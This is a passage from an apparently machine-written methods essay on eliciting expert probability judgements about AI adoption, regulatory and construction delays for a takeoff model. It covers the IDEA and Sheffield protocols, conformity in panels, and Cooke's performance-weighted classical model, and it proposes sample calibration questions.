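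The framework also avoids asking for 5% and 95% quantiles. In a small exercise, O'Hagan asked people to imagine a taxi journey. One group gave a time they were 95% sure it would not exceed, and the other gave a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. The framework therefore usually asks for the median and quartiles, which rest on judgements of equal likelihood. A friction study that needs 5% and 95% quantiles for scoring could also ask for quartiles to check whether the answers are consistent.

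Nobody knows which protocol is the most accurate, because nobody has randomly assigned enough real experts to each. The time each protocol takes is a more practical basis for choosing. The British workshop took a full day for three quantities, while IDEA can handle 20 to 30 questions in two to six weeks. The British project also combined methods by sending the experts a questionnaire about alternative scenarios a few days after the workshop. In a friction study, experts could likewise discuss one level of AI ability in person and answer a questionnaire about the other levels.

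### One question over two rounds

Take the earlier question about AI that reads chest X-rays without a radiologist's review. If the FDA authorises such a system within 15 years of the first announced application, how many months will it take? All the answers below are invented. Under IDEA, a manager at a device company might give 10 months as the lowest plausible value, 34 as the highest and 18 as the best guess, with 60% confidence in the range. The analyst stretches each side of the range by 90/60:

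lower end = 18 − (18 − 10) × 90/60 = 6 months

upper end = 18 + (34 − 18) × 90/60 = 42 months

| Invented panellist | Round 1: low / best / high | Round 2: low / best / high |
|---|---|---|
| Former FDA reviewer | 11 / 20 / 38 | 12 / 24 / 60 |
| Device-company manager | 6 / 18 / 42 | 6 / 18 / 42 |
| Radiologist | 21 / 48 / 102 | 14 / 30 / 80 |
| Health lawyer | 18 / 36 / 90 | 18 / 36 / 90 |
| AI developer | 4 / 8 / 13 | 5 / 17 / 38 |
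| Average | 12 / 26 / 57 | 11 / 25 / 62 |

The discussion reveals that the radiologist had included the time hospitals need to buy the system, which the question leaves out, and that the AI developer had assumed the first application would succeed. The lawyer argues that the FDA might demand a new kind of trial because no doctor would check the results, which persuades the former reviewer to raise the upper end from 38 months to 60.

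The best guesses now run from 17 to 36 months instead of 8 to 48, but their average has moved by only one month. The experts' ranges have widened from an average of 45 months to 51, because the panel has learned of a way for the process to go wrong. The facilitator can also record a reason for each revision. If the lawyer had dropped to 24 months without giving a reason, the facilitator should have asked why.

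The figures that go into a takeoff model should come from averaging the experts' whole distributions. The IDEA guide cites two large comparisons in which this worked better than averaging the ends of their ranges, a shortcut that is easy to explain to a panel.

Under the Sheffield framework, the same group might agree that an impartial observer would see a 25% chance of a delay under 15 months, a 60% chance of one under 28 months and a 25% chance of one over 40 months. The facilitator would fit a curve to those three probabilities and ask the group whether it looked right.

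### How accurate the experts were in a reliability study

The Australian defence study tested experts on questions with known answers. The Department of Defence was considering an aircraft it had never flown, which was given the pseudonym "Skua", and wanted to know how many it might lose. Hemming and colleagues used IDEA, with a two-day workshop between the rounds, and mixed calibration questions with the 17 target questions. Of the 20 people who finished, 11 had looked up or already knew the source of at least one calibration answer. That left nine experts and 14 usable calibration questions.

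Before the discussion, the typical expert's 90% intervals held the true value for 5 of the 14 questions (36%). Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who did better, though the sample was small. Averaging the nine experts' distributions produced 90% intervals that held the true value for 13 of the 14 questions (93%) but were about twice as wide as a typical expert's. When overconfident experts favor different values, their averaged distribution covers the whole range over which they disagree.

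Discussion and revision mainly helped the individuals. Eight of the nine improved, typically capturing two or three more true values, but six still failed the study's test of statistical accuracy. The pooled intervals captured 93% of the true values, as they had before. Most of the protection against overconfidence therefore came from averaging, which requires only a questionnaire sent to several people. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, likewise found that pooled judgements almost always beat individual ones, and that discussion improved judgements further.

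Fourteen questions are too few to show that the pool was as reliable as it looks. If its intervals contained the true answer only 75% of the time, it would still score 13 or better about one time in ten, assuming the questions were independent. Nearly all the questions also concerned past events, and delays in a world with much better AI are likely to be harder to forecast. The 36% is therefore a reason for caution about any single expert's range for a friction.

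### Learning or conformity

Experts' answers usually converge after feedback. Convergence should improve the result if the experts have learned from each other's evidence, but if they have only moved towards the majority, the panel looks more certain without knowing more. Conformity would be especially harmful when estimating frictions, because disagreement between experts makes the pooled range wide enough.

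In *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique" and wanted more rigorous questionnaires to replace it. Later experiments support part of this criticism. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, describe tasks in which the group's answer is biased from the start and sharing estimates pulls individuals even closer to it. They propose looking for information in the answers of people who resist influence, but a consensus rule pressures those same people to give way.

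Rowe and Wright's review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi groups beat simple averages of individual answers in 12 studies and lost in two, with two ties. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and lost in one, with two ties. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

Dalkey's experiments with students also suggest that people do more than conform. How far the students moved between rounds depended on their distance from the group's median and also on their distance from the true answer, which they had not seen. Conformity alone would explain only the effect of the median. But these were almanac questions, such as the number of telephones in Africa, and the group's median improved only slightly.

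Dalkey concluded that face-to-face discussion made group estimates worse more often than not, which seems to count against IDEA and the Sheffield framework. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for such conflicting results in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, which reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Letting some people influence the group more than others tended to help when the first estimates included a few extreme values, and to hurt when they were spread evenly around the middle. A few extreme estimates can distort a simple average, and discussion tends to bring them closer to the rest.

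Estimates of delay probably often include an extreme outlier. For example, most experts might say 3 to 8 years and one might say 60. Discussion may therefore help more with estimates of delay than it did with Dalkey's students, but taking the median gives much of the same protection against outliers without discussion. In an example from the IDEA guide, experts estimated the density of starfish on a reef. Three of them revised their answers after discussion, and the average fell from 10.16 to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14. All but one of the first-round answers were 0.50 or lower, so the first-round median was already far more accurate than the first-round average.

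Researchers can check for conformity by publishing both rounds of estimates and recording the reason for every change. They can also run two groups that don't communicate with each other. If both groups move to the same answer for the same reasons, learning is a more likely explanation than conformity.

### What recent AI studies add

Murray and colleagues ran two such groups in a pilot study of AI and cybercrime. They used Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and asked how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with help from an AI system that could solve exercises up to a given difficulty. They told the experts to assume a 25% chance without AI. For each of five exercises, the experts had 7.5 minutes to make a first estimate, 5 to discuss it and 2.5 to revise it.

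Discussion produced agreement within the groups but not between them. On the easiest exercise, the first group's answers narrowed from 27–35% to 28–29%. On the fourth exercise, that group finished at 55–60%, while both remaining members of the other group gave 33%. The first group thought such a capable system would make up for criminals' limited skills, while the second thought little could be learned from isolated puzzles about the messy work of a real attack. A study with only the first group would have reported a narrow range around 58% and missed the main source of uncertainty.

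The sample was tiny, since Murray and colleagues also had to exclude two experts who had misread the question, and the AI systems of early 2025 are long out of date. The disagreement is still relevant to frictions because it was about how much an ability shown in a test changes what happens in the world, and a panel on adoption delays has to make the same kind of judgement. Running two panels per friction would therefore be worth the extra effort for the delays that matter most to the takeoff model.

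Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates with each exercise because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Asking about increasingly capable AI could create similar pressure to shorten or lengthen each successive delay, so the order of the questions should differ between panellists.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that fifteen minutes per question was too short. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a version for models with tens of parameters, each estimated at five levels of AI capability. Experts complete both rounds in their own time over a longer period. This format would suit a friction study with several delays and levels of AI capability, although the IDEA guide warns that discussions by email or web forum can leave experts less engaged and some disagreements unresolved. A short video call about the questions with the widest spread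 of estimates would be a reasonable compromise.

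## Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by tested performance

A plain average gives an overconfident expert as much weight as a reliable one, and years of experience do not show who is reliable. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing experts with calibration questions and giving those who do well more weight on the target questions.

The method is called the "classical model" because it uses a test from classical statistics. An expert who gives percentiles is in effect stating a hypothesis about how often the truth will fall in each part of the range, and the calibration questions provide the data to test it.

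### The calibration score

For every question, each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands, which from lowest to highest should hold 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers if the expert's probabilities are right. Call these expected shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and call the shares that the analyst observes s. The distance between them is

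I(s, p) = sum over the four bands of sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

An empty band adds nothing. The distance is zero if the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and it grows as they move apart. With N calibration questions,

calibration score = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I(s, p)

When the expert's percentiles are right, 2N × I(s, p) varies only by luck and roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. The distribution has 3 degrees of freedom because any three of the shares determine the fourth. The score is therefore a p-value, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

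Suppose two experts answer 10 calibration questions. Expert A has 1, 4, 4 and 1 true answers in the four bands:

I = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.044

2N × I = 20 × 0.044 = 0.89

A chi-squared variable exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time, so A scores 0.83. Expert B has 4, 2, 1 and 3:

I = 0.4 × ln(8) + 0.2 × ln(0.44) + 0.1 × ln(0.22) + 0.3 × ln(6) ≈ 1.057

2N × I = 20 × 1.057 = 21.1

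B scores about 0.0001. Seven of the ten answers fell outside B's 90% ranges, and a well-calibrated expert would do this badly only about once in 10,000 tests.

The score uses all four bands, so it can penalise an expert even if their 90% ranges are wide enough. If an expert's medians for construction delays are nearly always too long, most of the true answers will fall in the second band and few in the third, and the score will drop. This is usually a merit, but Hemming, Hanea and colleagues point out an odd side effect in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. By convention, a true answer that equals the median counts in the second band. An expert whose median was exactly right on nine questions out of ten could therefore have 1, 9, 0 and 0 answers in the four bands, which gives a score of 0.003.

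### The information score

The second score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are. For each question, the analyst first sets a background range, which runs from the lowest to the highest of all the experts' percentiles and the true answer, plus 10% of that distance at each end. If rᵢ is the share of the background range that band i takes up, then for one question

information score = sum over the four bands of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

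For example, two engineers might be asked how many months a finished data centre waited for its grid connection. The first answers 12, 30 and 72, the second 24, 30 and 36, and the true wait was 40. The answers span 12 to 72 months, so the background range runs from 6 to 78. The first engineer's bands take up 8%, 25%, 58% and 8% of that range, which gives an information score of 0.10. The second engineer's take up 25%, 8%, 8% and 58%, which gives 1.31. The second engineer scores higher even though the true wait fell outside their range, because the information score does not depend on whether the expert was right.

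The analyst averages the score over all the questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, plotted these averages for 322 experts from past studies. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 3.81, with a median of 1.47. Hanea and Nane also show that the score depends on more than the width of an expert's range. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who gives percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 scores 1.15, about the same as one who gives 40, 50 and 60, because the first expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

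### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores if the calibration score reaches a cutoff, and zero otherwise. Suppose A's information score averages 0.6 and B's averages 1.8.

| Expert | Answers in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight without cutoff | Weight with cutoff of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
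| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 99.96% | 100% |
| B | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 0.0001 | 1.8 | 0.0002 | 0.04% | 0% |

B's ranges are three times as informative, but this makes almost no difference to the weights, because calibration scores in a panel usually differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, while information scores differ by a factor of about three. Information affects the weights mainly when experts are all reasonably well calibrated. If a third expert, C, has 1, 6, 2 and 1 answers in the bands, C's calibration score is 0.39. With an information score of 1.2, C's product is 0.47, and the weights become 51% for A and 49% for C.

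The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' distributions for each target question. Suppose A's distribution gives a 30% chance that the FDA approves the X-ray system within 24 months, C's gives 60% and B's gives 95%. The performance-weighted answer is 0.51 × 30% + 0.49 × 60% = 45%. Equal weights would give 62%.

The cutoff is meant to make honest answers an expert's best strategy. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an expert gets the highest expected score only by stating his or her true beliefs. The product of the calibration and information scores does not guarantee this. The information score has no upper limit, because an expert can always move the percentiles closer together. The calibration score can become tiny, but with a fixed number of questions it never reaches zero. In principle, an expert could therefore give ranges so narrow that the information score more than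 makes up for poor calibration. The cutoff prevents this by giving zero weight to any expert whose calibration score falls below it.

In practice nobody could play this trick, because B would need an information score of about 5,000 to match A. Experts are more likely to be tempted to give ranges that are slightly too narrow. The cutoff offers less protection against this, because the guarantee holds only as the number of calibration questions grows large. With ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges capture eight true answers can get a calibration score of 0.83, while one who captures nine can score at most 0.68 and one who captures all ten at most 0.55. Slightly narrow ranges can therefore raise both the calibration score and the information score.

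The theory allows any cutoff above zero, so analysts usually choose the one that gives the pooled experts the highest product of calibration and information scores. To find it, they try each expert's calibration score as the cutoff, pool the experts who remain, and score the pool on the calibration questions as if it were one more expert. Many also use "item weights", which combine an expert's overall calibration score with their information score for each question. A lawyer who gives a wide range on a question about insurers then counts for less on that question without losing influence on the others.

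Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a panel with a task much like estimating AI frictions. The panel estimated what fishing and other services of the Great Lakes would have been worth if ships had never brought in invasive species, which nobody can observe. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions and 41 target questions. Their calibration scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45. Two experts received weights of 65% and 35%, and the other seven received none. The equal-weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.044, and the performance-weighted pool had a score of 0.93. The two pools' median estimates were similar, but the equal-weighted ranges were on average 34% wider.

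### The record against equal weighting

By 2006, analysts had used the method in 45 contracted panels, on subjects such as nuclear safety. In 44 of them, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and information. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives two reasons to discount that figure. The score uses the same formula that sets the weights. The comparison also reused the questions that had determined the weights, so it could not show whether the weights would work on other questions.

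A fairer test computes the weights from some of the calibration questions and scores the pools on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies run between 2006 and March 2015. In a study with ten calibration questions, they computed weights from eight, scored both pools on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the two. Performance weighting had the higher average score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 1,000 tries.

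However, performance weighting had a smaller advantage on the hidden questions. Its typical combined score there was 1.4 times that of equal weighting, compared with 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights. The ratio also varied widely, from 7.5 in the best study to 0.44 in the worst, so performance weighting can score much worse than equal weighting in a single study.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 42. The 49 include the earlier 33, so this is an update rather than a separate confirmation. The average calibration score on hidden questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. Performance weighting was slightly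 worse calibrated, but it did better overall because its distributions were more concentrated.

This fits what the Australian defence study found about averaging. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, only 87 of 320 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Yet no equal-weighted pool scored below 0.04, so averaging alone removed most of the overconfidence. In a friction study, performance weights should therefore produce narrower ranges, but probably not more reliable ones.

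The hidden-question test has its own weaknesses. Two questions barely distinguish a reliable pool from an overconfident one. Ranges that capture 90% of true answers will contain both answers 81% of the time, and ranges that capture only 80% will still contain both 64% of the time. Colson and Cooke accept that the test has little power but say this affects both methods equally. Chance does affect both equally, but when the test of calibration is weak, the comparison depends more on information, where performance weighting is stronger. Cooke is also an author of both the 2017 and 2020 evaluations.

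Other researchers' results were more mixed. Robert Clemen, who first asked how the method would do on hidden questions, removed one calibration question at a time and found that performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which chance could easily explain. Lin and Cheng used the same technique on 40 studies and found no significant difference. Cooke replied, correctly, that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve equal weight, and the pool says 50%. If the analyst removes one tail to test the pool on, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pool gives that tail only a 32% chance. The reverse happens when the analyst removes a head, so the pool looks bad on every toss although nothing is wrong with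 it.

Justin Eggstaff and colleagues avoided this bias by testing every possible split of the questions in 62 studies, and performance weighting won in 45. They also checked which pool's median was closer to the truth, a measure that does not come from Cooke's formula. The performance-weighted median was closer in 74% of comparisons.

Performance weighting makes medians modestly more accurate. Cooke and colleagues found that a simple average of the experts' medians had a typical error 65% larger than that of the performance-weighted pool and 46% larger than that of the equal-weighted pool. These figures imply that equal weighting's error was about 13% larger than performance weighting's. Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from asking experts for whole distributions and pooling those, which needs no calibration questions.

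### Whether good scores reflect skill

Weighting experts by their scores is justified only if high scores reflect more than luck. An expert may be tired on the day, or the questions may happen to suit one person. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel. For each question, they gave each artificial expert the answer of a randomly chosen panellist, and they repeated the shuffle 1,000 times per study. If the panellists do not differ in skill, the shuffled panels should score much like the originals.

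If experts differed only by chance, the original panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. The very low scores were especially hard to reproduce by shuffling, so the test is most convincing as evidence that some experts are persistently bad at stating their uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues still expect that in about a fifth of panels the experts do not differ in any lasting way, and in those panels the weights would mostly reflect noise.

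The shuffling test shows that skill carries over from one calibration question to the next. Cooke's model assumes that it also carries over to the target questions, which is a larger assumption for AI frictions than for most subjects. A grid engineer who is well calibrated about grid connections in the 2020s may not be when AI plans the work. Scoring experts on the calibration questions can at least remove those who are overconfident even about the familiar case.

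### How much ten questions can show

Critics have long complained that panels use too few calibration questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements, a number that no panel is likely to reach.

Cooke's defenders can reply that the method does not depend on such small differences. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Ten questions are enough to tell A from B but, as Hanea and Nane acknowledge, not A from C. In one of their examples, two experts give identical answers except that one has four medians that are exactly right, which lowers that expert's score from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should treat all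 scores above about 0.05 as good and not read much into the differences between them.

The weighting formula conflicts with this advice, because it gives an expert with a calibration score of 0.83 about twice the weight of an equally informative expert with 0.39. An analyst who follows the advice could use the calibration score only to exclude experts below a fixed cutoff, and weight the rest equally. This would depart from Cooke's model, and the cross-validation record would not apply to it directly.

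More questions help. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, while Hanea and Nane now advise at least 15 if the panel has a full day and no more than 35 target questions. But extra questions add little if their answers share a cause. Suppose a friction study asks about waits for grid connections in six neighbouring regions in the same year, and an unexpected shortage of transformers lengthened all six. An expert who did not foresee the shortage will get all six wrong because of one mistake.

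The chi-squared formula assumes that the questions are independent. When they share a cause, the formula makes well-calibrated experts look poorly calibrated. In simulations reported in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), a test that should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. Calleo also found that in three real studies from the social sciences, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the conclusions about individual experts depended on how Calleo modelled the dependence. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions carries more information than about 15 independent ones.

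A simple correction replaces N in the formula with the effective number of questions. If expert B's ten questions counted as only six, 2N × I would fall from 21.1 to 12.7 and B's score would rise from 0.0001 to 0.005. B would still be below the cutoff, but the correction could lift an expert nearer to the cutoff above it. A better remedy is to choose questions whose answers depend on different causes, drawn from several years, places and kinds of project.

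### Unstable weights and panels of one

Choosing the best cutoff often leaves very few experts. Item weights gave all the weight to one expert in 13 of the 33 studies, and weights that stay the same for all questions did so in 15. Colson and Cooke explain that the other experts had not necessarily done badly, but adding a second expert would often have diluted the best one's answers.

A few calibration questions can determine which experts receive weight. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them had weights that ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general but cannot support the particular weights in any one study.

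Hanea and Nane answer the complaint that the method throws experts away: "weight zero does not mean value zero." Experts with zero weight still help set the background range, and their knowledge often overlaps with that of the weighted experts. In an earlier ice-sheet study, only two experts had weight in the final pool. When the analysts removed a third expert, whose weight was zero, from the panel, the pool's calibration score fell from 0.7 to 0.3.

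This answer is only partly satisfying, because an expert given zero weight can affect the calculation but their opinion about the target question is still missing from the result. That loss could be serious for frictions. In the AI and cybercrime pilot, the two groups disagreed about how much an ability shown in a test changes what happens in the world. Calibration questions about past events would not have settled which group was right, but giving one person all the weight would have removed the disagreement from the result. A takeoff model would then use a narrow distribution for a delay on which informed people differ widely.

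Analysts can skip the search for the best cutoff so that every expert keeps some weight, although in a panel like A and B's, the badly calibrated experts' share will be negligible. They can also recalculate the result leaving out each expert and each calibration question in turn, and publish the range. They should use separate calibration questions for each of the three frictions and keep the results apart. With a single pooled test, a grid engineer who happened to score best could decide the panel's answer about medical approvals.

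### When the weights are worth the effort

Performance weighting takes considerably more work than averaging. The analyst has to find questions that have answers the experts do not know, then choose the best set. In the 2018 ice-sheet study, choosing the set took longer than coming up with the candidates. Cooke and colleagues say the two main obstacles are the time this takes and the shortage of analysts who understand the statistics. They also advise against mailing questionnaires to large numbers of experts. Interviews or supervised sessions work better but cost more. When the World Health Organization ran panels remotely, the experts did less well than those in the 33 studies, possibly because the panels were remote.

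Hemming and colleagues tested how much the extra work of performance weighting improves results. They took answers from an earlier IDEA study, in which 58 people in eight groups had forecast 13 quantities for the Great Barrier Reef, and combined each group's answers in several ways. The typical group's calibration score was 0.36 with equal weights and no better with performance weights. Its information score rose from 1.14 to about 1.6 with most forms of performance weighting, and the ranges narrowed by about a tenth of the background range. They set and tested the weights on the same questions, so the results may overstate even this modest gain.

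They conclude that performance weights can help but that "there is no guarantee" they will. They consider the effort justified when a lot of money is at stake or when somebody may challenge the result in court, as with the Great Lakes fisheries. When resources are short, they consider an equal-weighted average an effective alternative and much safer than relying on a single well-credentialed expert. They also see a benefit largely separate from narrower ranges, which is that calibration questions give readers evidence that the final combination deserves some trust, even if the analyst ends up using equal weights.

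They add that Cooke's scores suit some purposes better than others. If a decision-maker only wants a best estimate and a range, checking how often the ranges contain the true value is enough. If the answers will feed a simulation that draws values from the whole distribution, the check should also cover whether the true value falls equally often above and below the median. A takeoff model is such a simulation, which counts in favour of the classical model.

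The case for weighting experts by tested performance is stronger for delays in physical buildout, where many finished projects can serve as tests and the experts' skill at judging them has a fair chance of carrying over. Regulatory delays depend more on what a few officials and politicians decide. Colson and Cooke, citing Granger Morgan, warn that when an outcome depends heavily on people's behaviour, there may be no predictive expertise to find.

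Weights do not need to be precise, or used at all, if they would not change the model's output. The analyst can check this before writing any calibration questions by running the takeoff model once with each expert's distribution for a friction and everything else unchanged. The pool is a weighted average of those distributions, so any probability it produces must lie between the lowest and highest individual results. If the chance of a takeoff longer than five years ranges from 20% to 25% across experts, no weighting scheme can move the answer by more than five percentage points. If it ranges from 10% to 70%, the weights matter a great deal, and a second session with 15 good calibration questions is probably worth paying for.

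## Test questions for regulation, adoption and construction delays

A calibration question about delays needs an answer that is on record but that the experts do not remember. Famous cases are unsuitable because experts often know the answers. For example, most lawyers who work on AI know when the European Union's main rules for it start, so asking them for that date would not test how well they judge uncertain dates. In the Australian defence study, more than half of the people who finished had looked up or already knew the source of at least one answer. Figures from long statistical tables are safer, because even someone who has read the table has probably forgotten them.

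The test question should also resemble the target. If the target is the wait for one approval, an official median is a weak test, because an expert can know the median and still misjudge how far a single case may lie from it. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 US federal environmental reviews of the most demanding kind. Agencies finished 118 within a year, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years. To test the width of an expert's range, an analyst can draw one review at random from the public data and ask how many months it took.

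The answer must also be available before the session or within a few months after it, so that the scores are ready in time to affect the result. A research group's estimate can serve as the answer only if its likely error is small compared with the experts' ranges.

Some of the ten questions below meet these conditions better than others. A real study needs ten to fifteen questions for each friction, because three or four are too few to identify a bad expert. With four questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time would still have a 31% chance of capturing at least three of the answers.

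### Regulation

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Among US environmental impact statements completed in 2024, what was the median time from the notice that opened the review to the final statement? | 2.2 years |
| For what percentage of energy-related US federal actions did agencies use the shortest form of environmental review? | 91% |
| In 2023 the European Commission requested technical standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. How many months after that deadline did the first one appear? | 18 |

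The median of 2.2 years covers only reviews that ended in 2024. If ten reviews began in 2022 and six have finished, those six make the process look too quick, because the four slowest are missing. The Council on Environmental Quality suggests statistical methods that account for unfinished reviews. Because the question specifies reviews "completed in 2024", 2.2 years is the correct calibration answer, but a modeller should not use it as the expected length of a review that starts today.

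The 91% comes from Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026), which analysed a public database of environmental reviews. Experts are likely to remember the long disputes, so the question tests whether they assume those disputes are typical.

The question about standards relies on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's researchers last updated in October 2026. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline in August 2025. One standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The delay to the law itself would make a worse question because a panel of regulatory specialists would know the answer. The EU moved the start of the rules for one group of high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and outlets such as EUbusiness covered the decision (*Final green light for simpler, streamlined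 EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

A delayed law can also be replaced before it takes effect, as Colorado's AI law was. It was due to start in February 2026, and the state later moved the date to June. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* explains that the new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. Those obligations will never start, so a question about "the delay to Colorado's AI law" has no correct answer in months, even though the new law starts 11 months after the original date.

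An analyst also should not ask how much faster builders would work without permits. In *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, Bagley (2026) reviewed the American evidence and found strong support for the claim that federal permitting substantially slows infrastructure. But the studies do not allow a reliable estimate of the effect's size, partly because nobody can observe the projects that developers never proposed.

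### Adoption

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| AI tools raised the coding activity of developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, by as much as 180%. By what percentage did they raise software releases? | 30% |
| What percentage of Python functions by US developers on GitHub did AI write, according to a study published in *Science* in 2026? | 29% |
| Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, how many years after a technology's invention did a country adopt it, on average? | 45 |

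The gap between coding and releases is the closest of these to what a takeoff model needs, because it compares a gain in capability with a gain in output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding interactive coding agents brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. They also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

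They attribute the gap to the human steps between writing code and shipping it, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity this low means that more of one input does little to make up for a shortage of the other. As an illustration, let *C* be the amount of coding and *H* the human work around it, such as review and testing, with both starting at 1:

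releases = (0.57 × C⁻³ + 0.43 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25, and the weight of 0.57 reproduces the measured gap, in which releases rise to 1.30 when *C* rises to 2.8. If coding became unlimited and nothing else changed, releases would rise only to 1.32. Nearly all of any further gain would have to come from the other steps, which AI may also take over. The study measures a shortfall in output, so a modeller cannot use it to estimate how many years the shortfall will last.

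The share of Python functions comes from *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), which used a trained classifier to recognise AI-written code in over 30 million commits. The final wording should state which months the figure covers, because the share can change quickly. The classifier makes errors, so the true share may differ somewhat from 29%.

The average of 45 years is from Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). Many economists of technology diffusion will know it, so it suits managers better. It is also further from the target, because it measures how long a technology took to reach a country, while the target question on customer support is about when AI will do half of the work. The analyst could instead ask economists about one technology in one country.

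None of the three answers measures hours of work, nor do the Census Bureau's figures on firms that use AI. A firm counts as a user whether one employee or every employee works with AI, so the share of firms can be far higher than the share of work. A survey that records the hours workers spend using AI matches the customer-support question better, though an hour spent using AI is different from an hour of work that AI replaces.

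### Physical buildout

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| On the trend from 2022 to 2025, how many months did world production of robotic arms take to double? | 98 |
| How many months passed between groundbreaking and trial car production at Tesla's Shanghai factory? | 8 |
| US fighter-plane production was growing 1.25-fold a year before wartime mobilisation. By what factor did it grow each year afterwards? | 2.8 |
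| How many high-precision planetary gearboxes of the kind used in robots does the world make in a year? | 3 million |

All four answers come from Epoch AI's April 2026 study of robot production. The Shanghai figure is a matter of record, though some engineers will remember it. The others are estimates, and the number of gearboxes is especially uncertain because manufacturers publish little. The study's production figures can supply more questions:

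| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months |

The doubling times differ by a factor of 16, so an expert who has followed only the news about humanoids will probably be far too optimistic about arms. Epoch AI considers the humanoid trend unreliable because it starts from a few hundred machines and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Quadrupeds have customers who use them for inspection and security, so their trend is a better guide.

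Grid connections, data centres and chip factories are closer than robots to the buildout that limits a takeoff. An analyst can write questions about individual past projects of these kinds. A utility's records show when a site applied for a connection and when it first drew power. For a data centre or chip factory, the analyst can measure the time from the building permit to the first commercial operation. The projects should come from a complete list that includes abandoned ones, because a list of successes would make experts who expect short delays look more accurate than they are. They should also span several regions and years to keep the answers independent.

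### How elicited forecasts of energy costs turned out

Questions about past events test whether experts can state their uncertainty, but a friction study needs experts to forecast. Energy researchers have asked experts for probability distributions of future technology costs since at least 2007, and some of the outcomes are now known.

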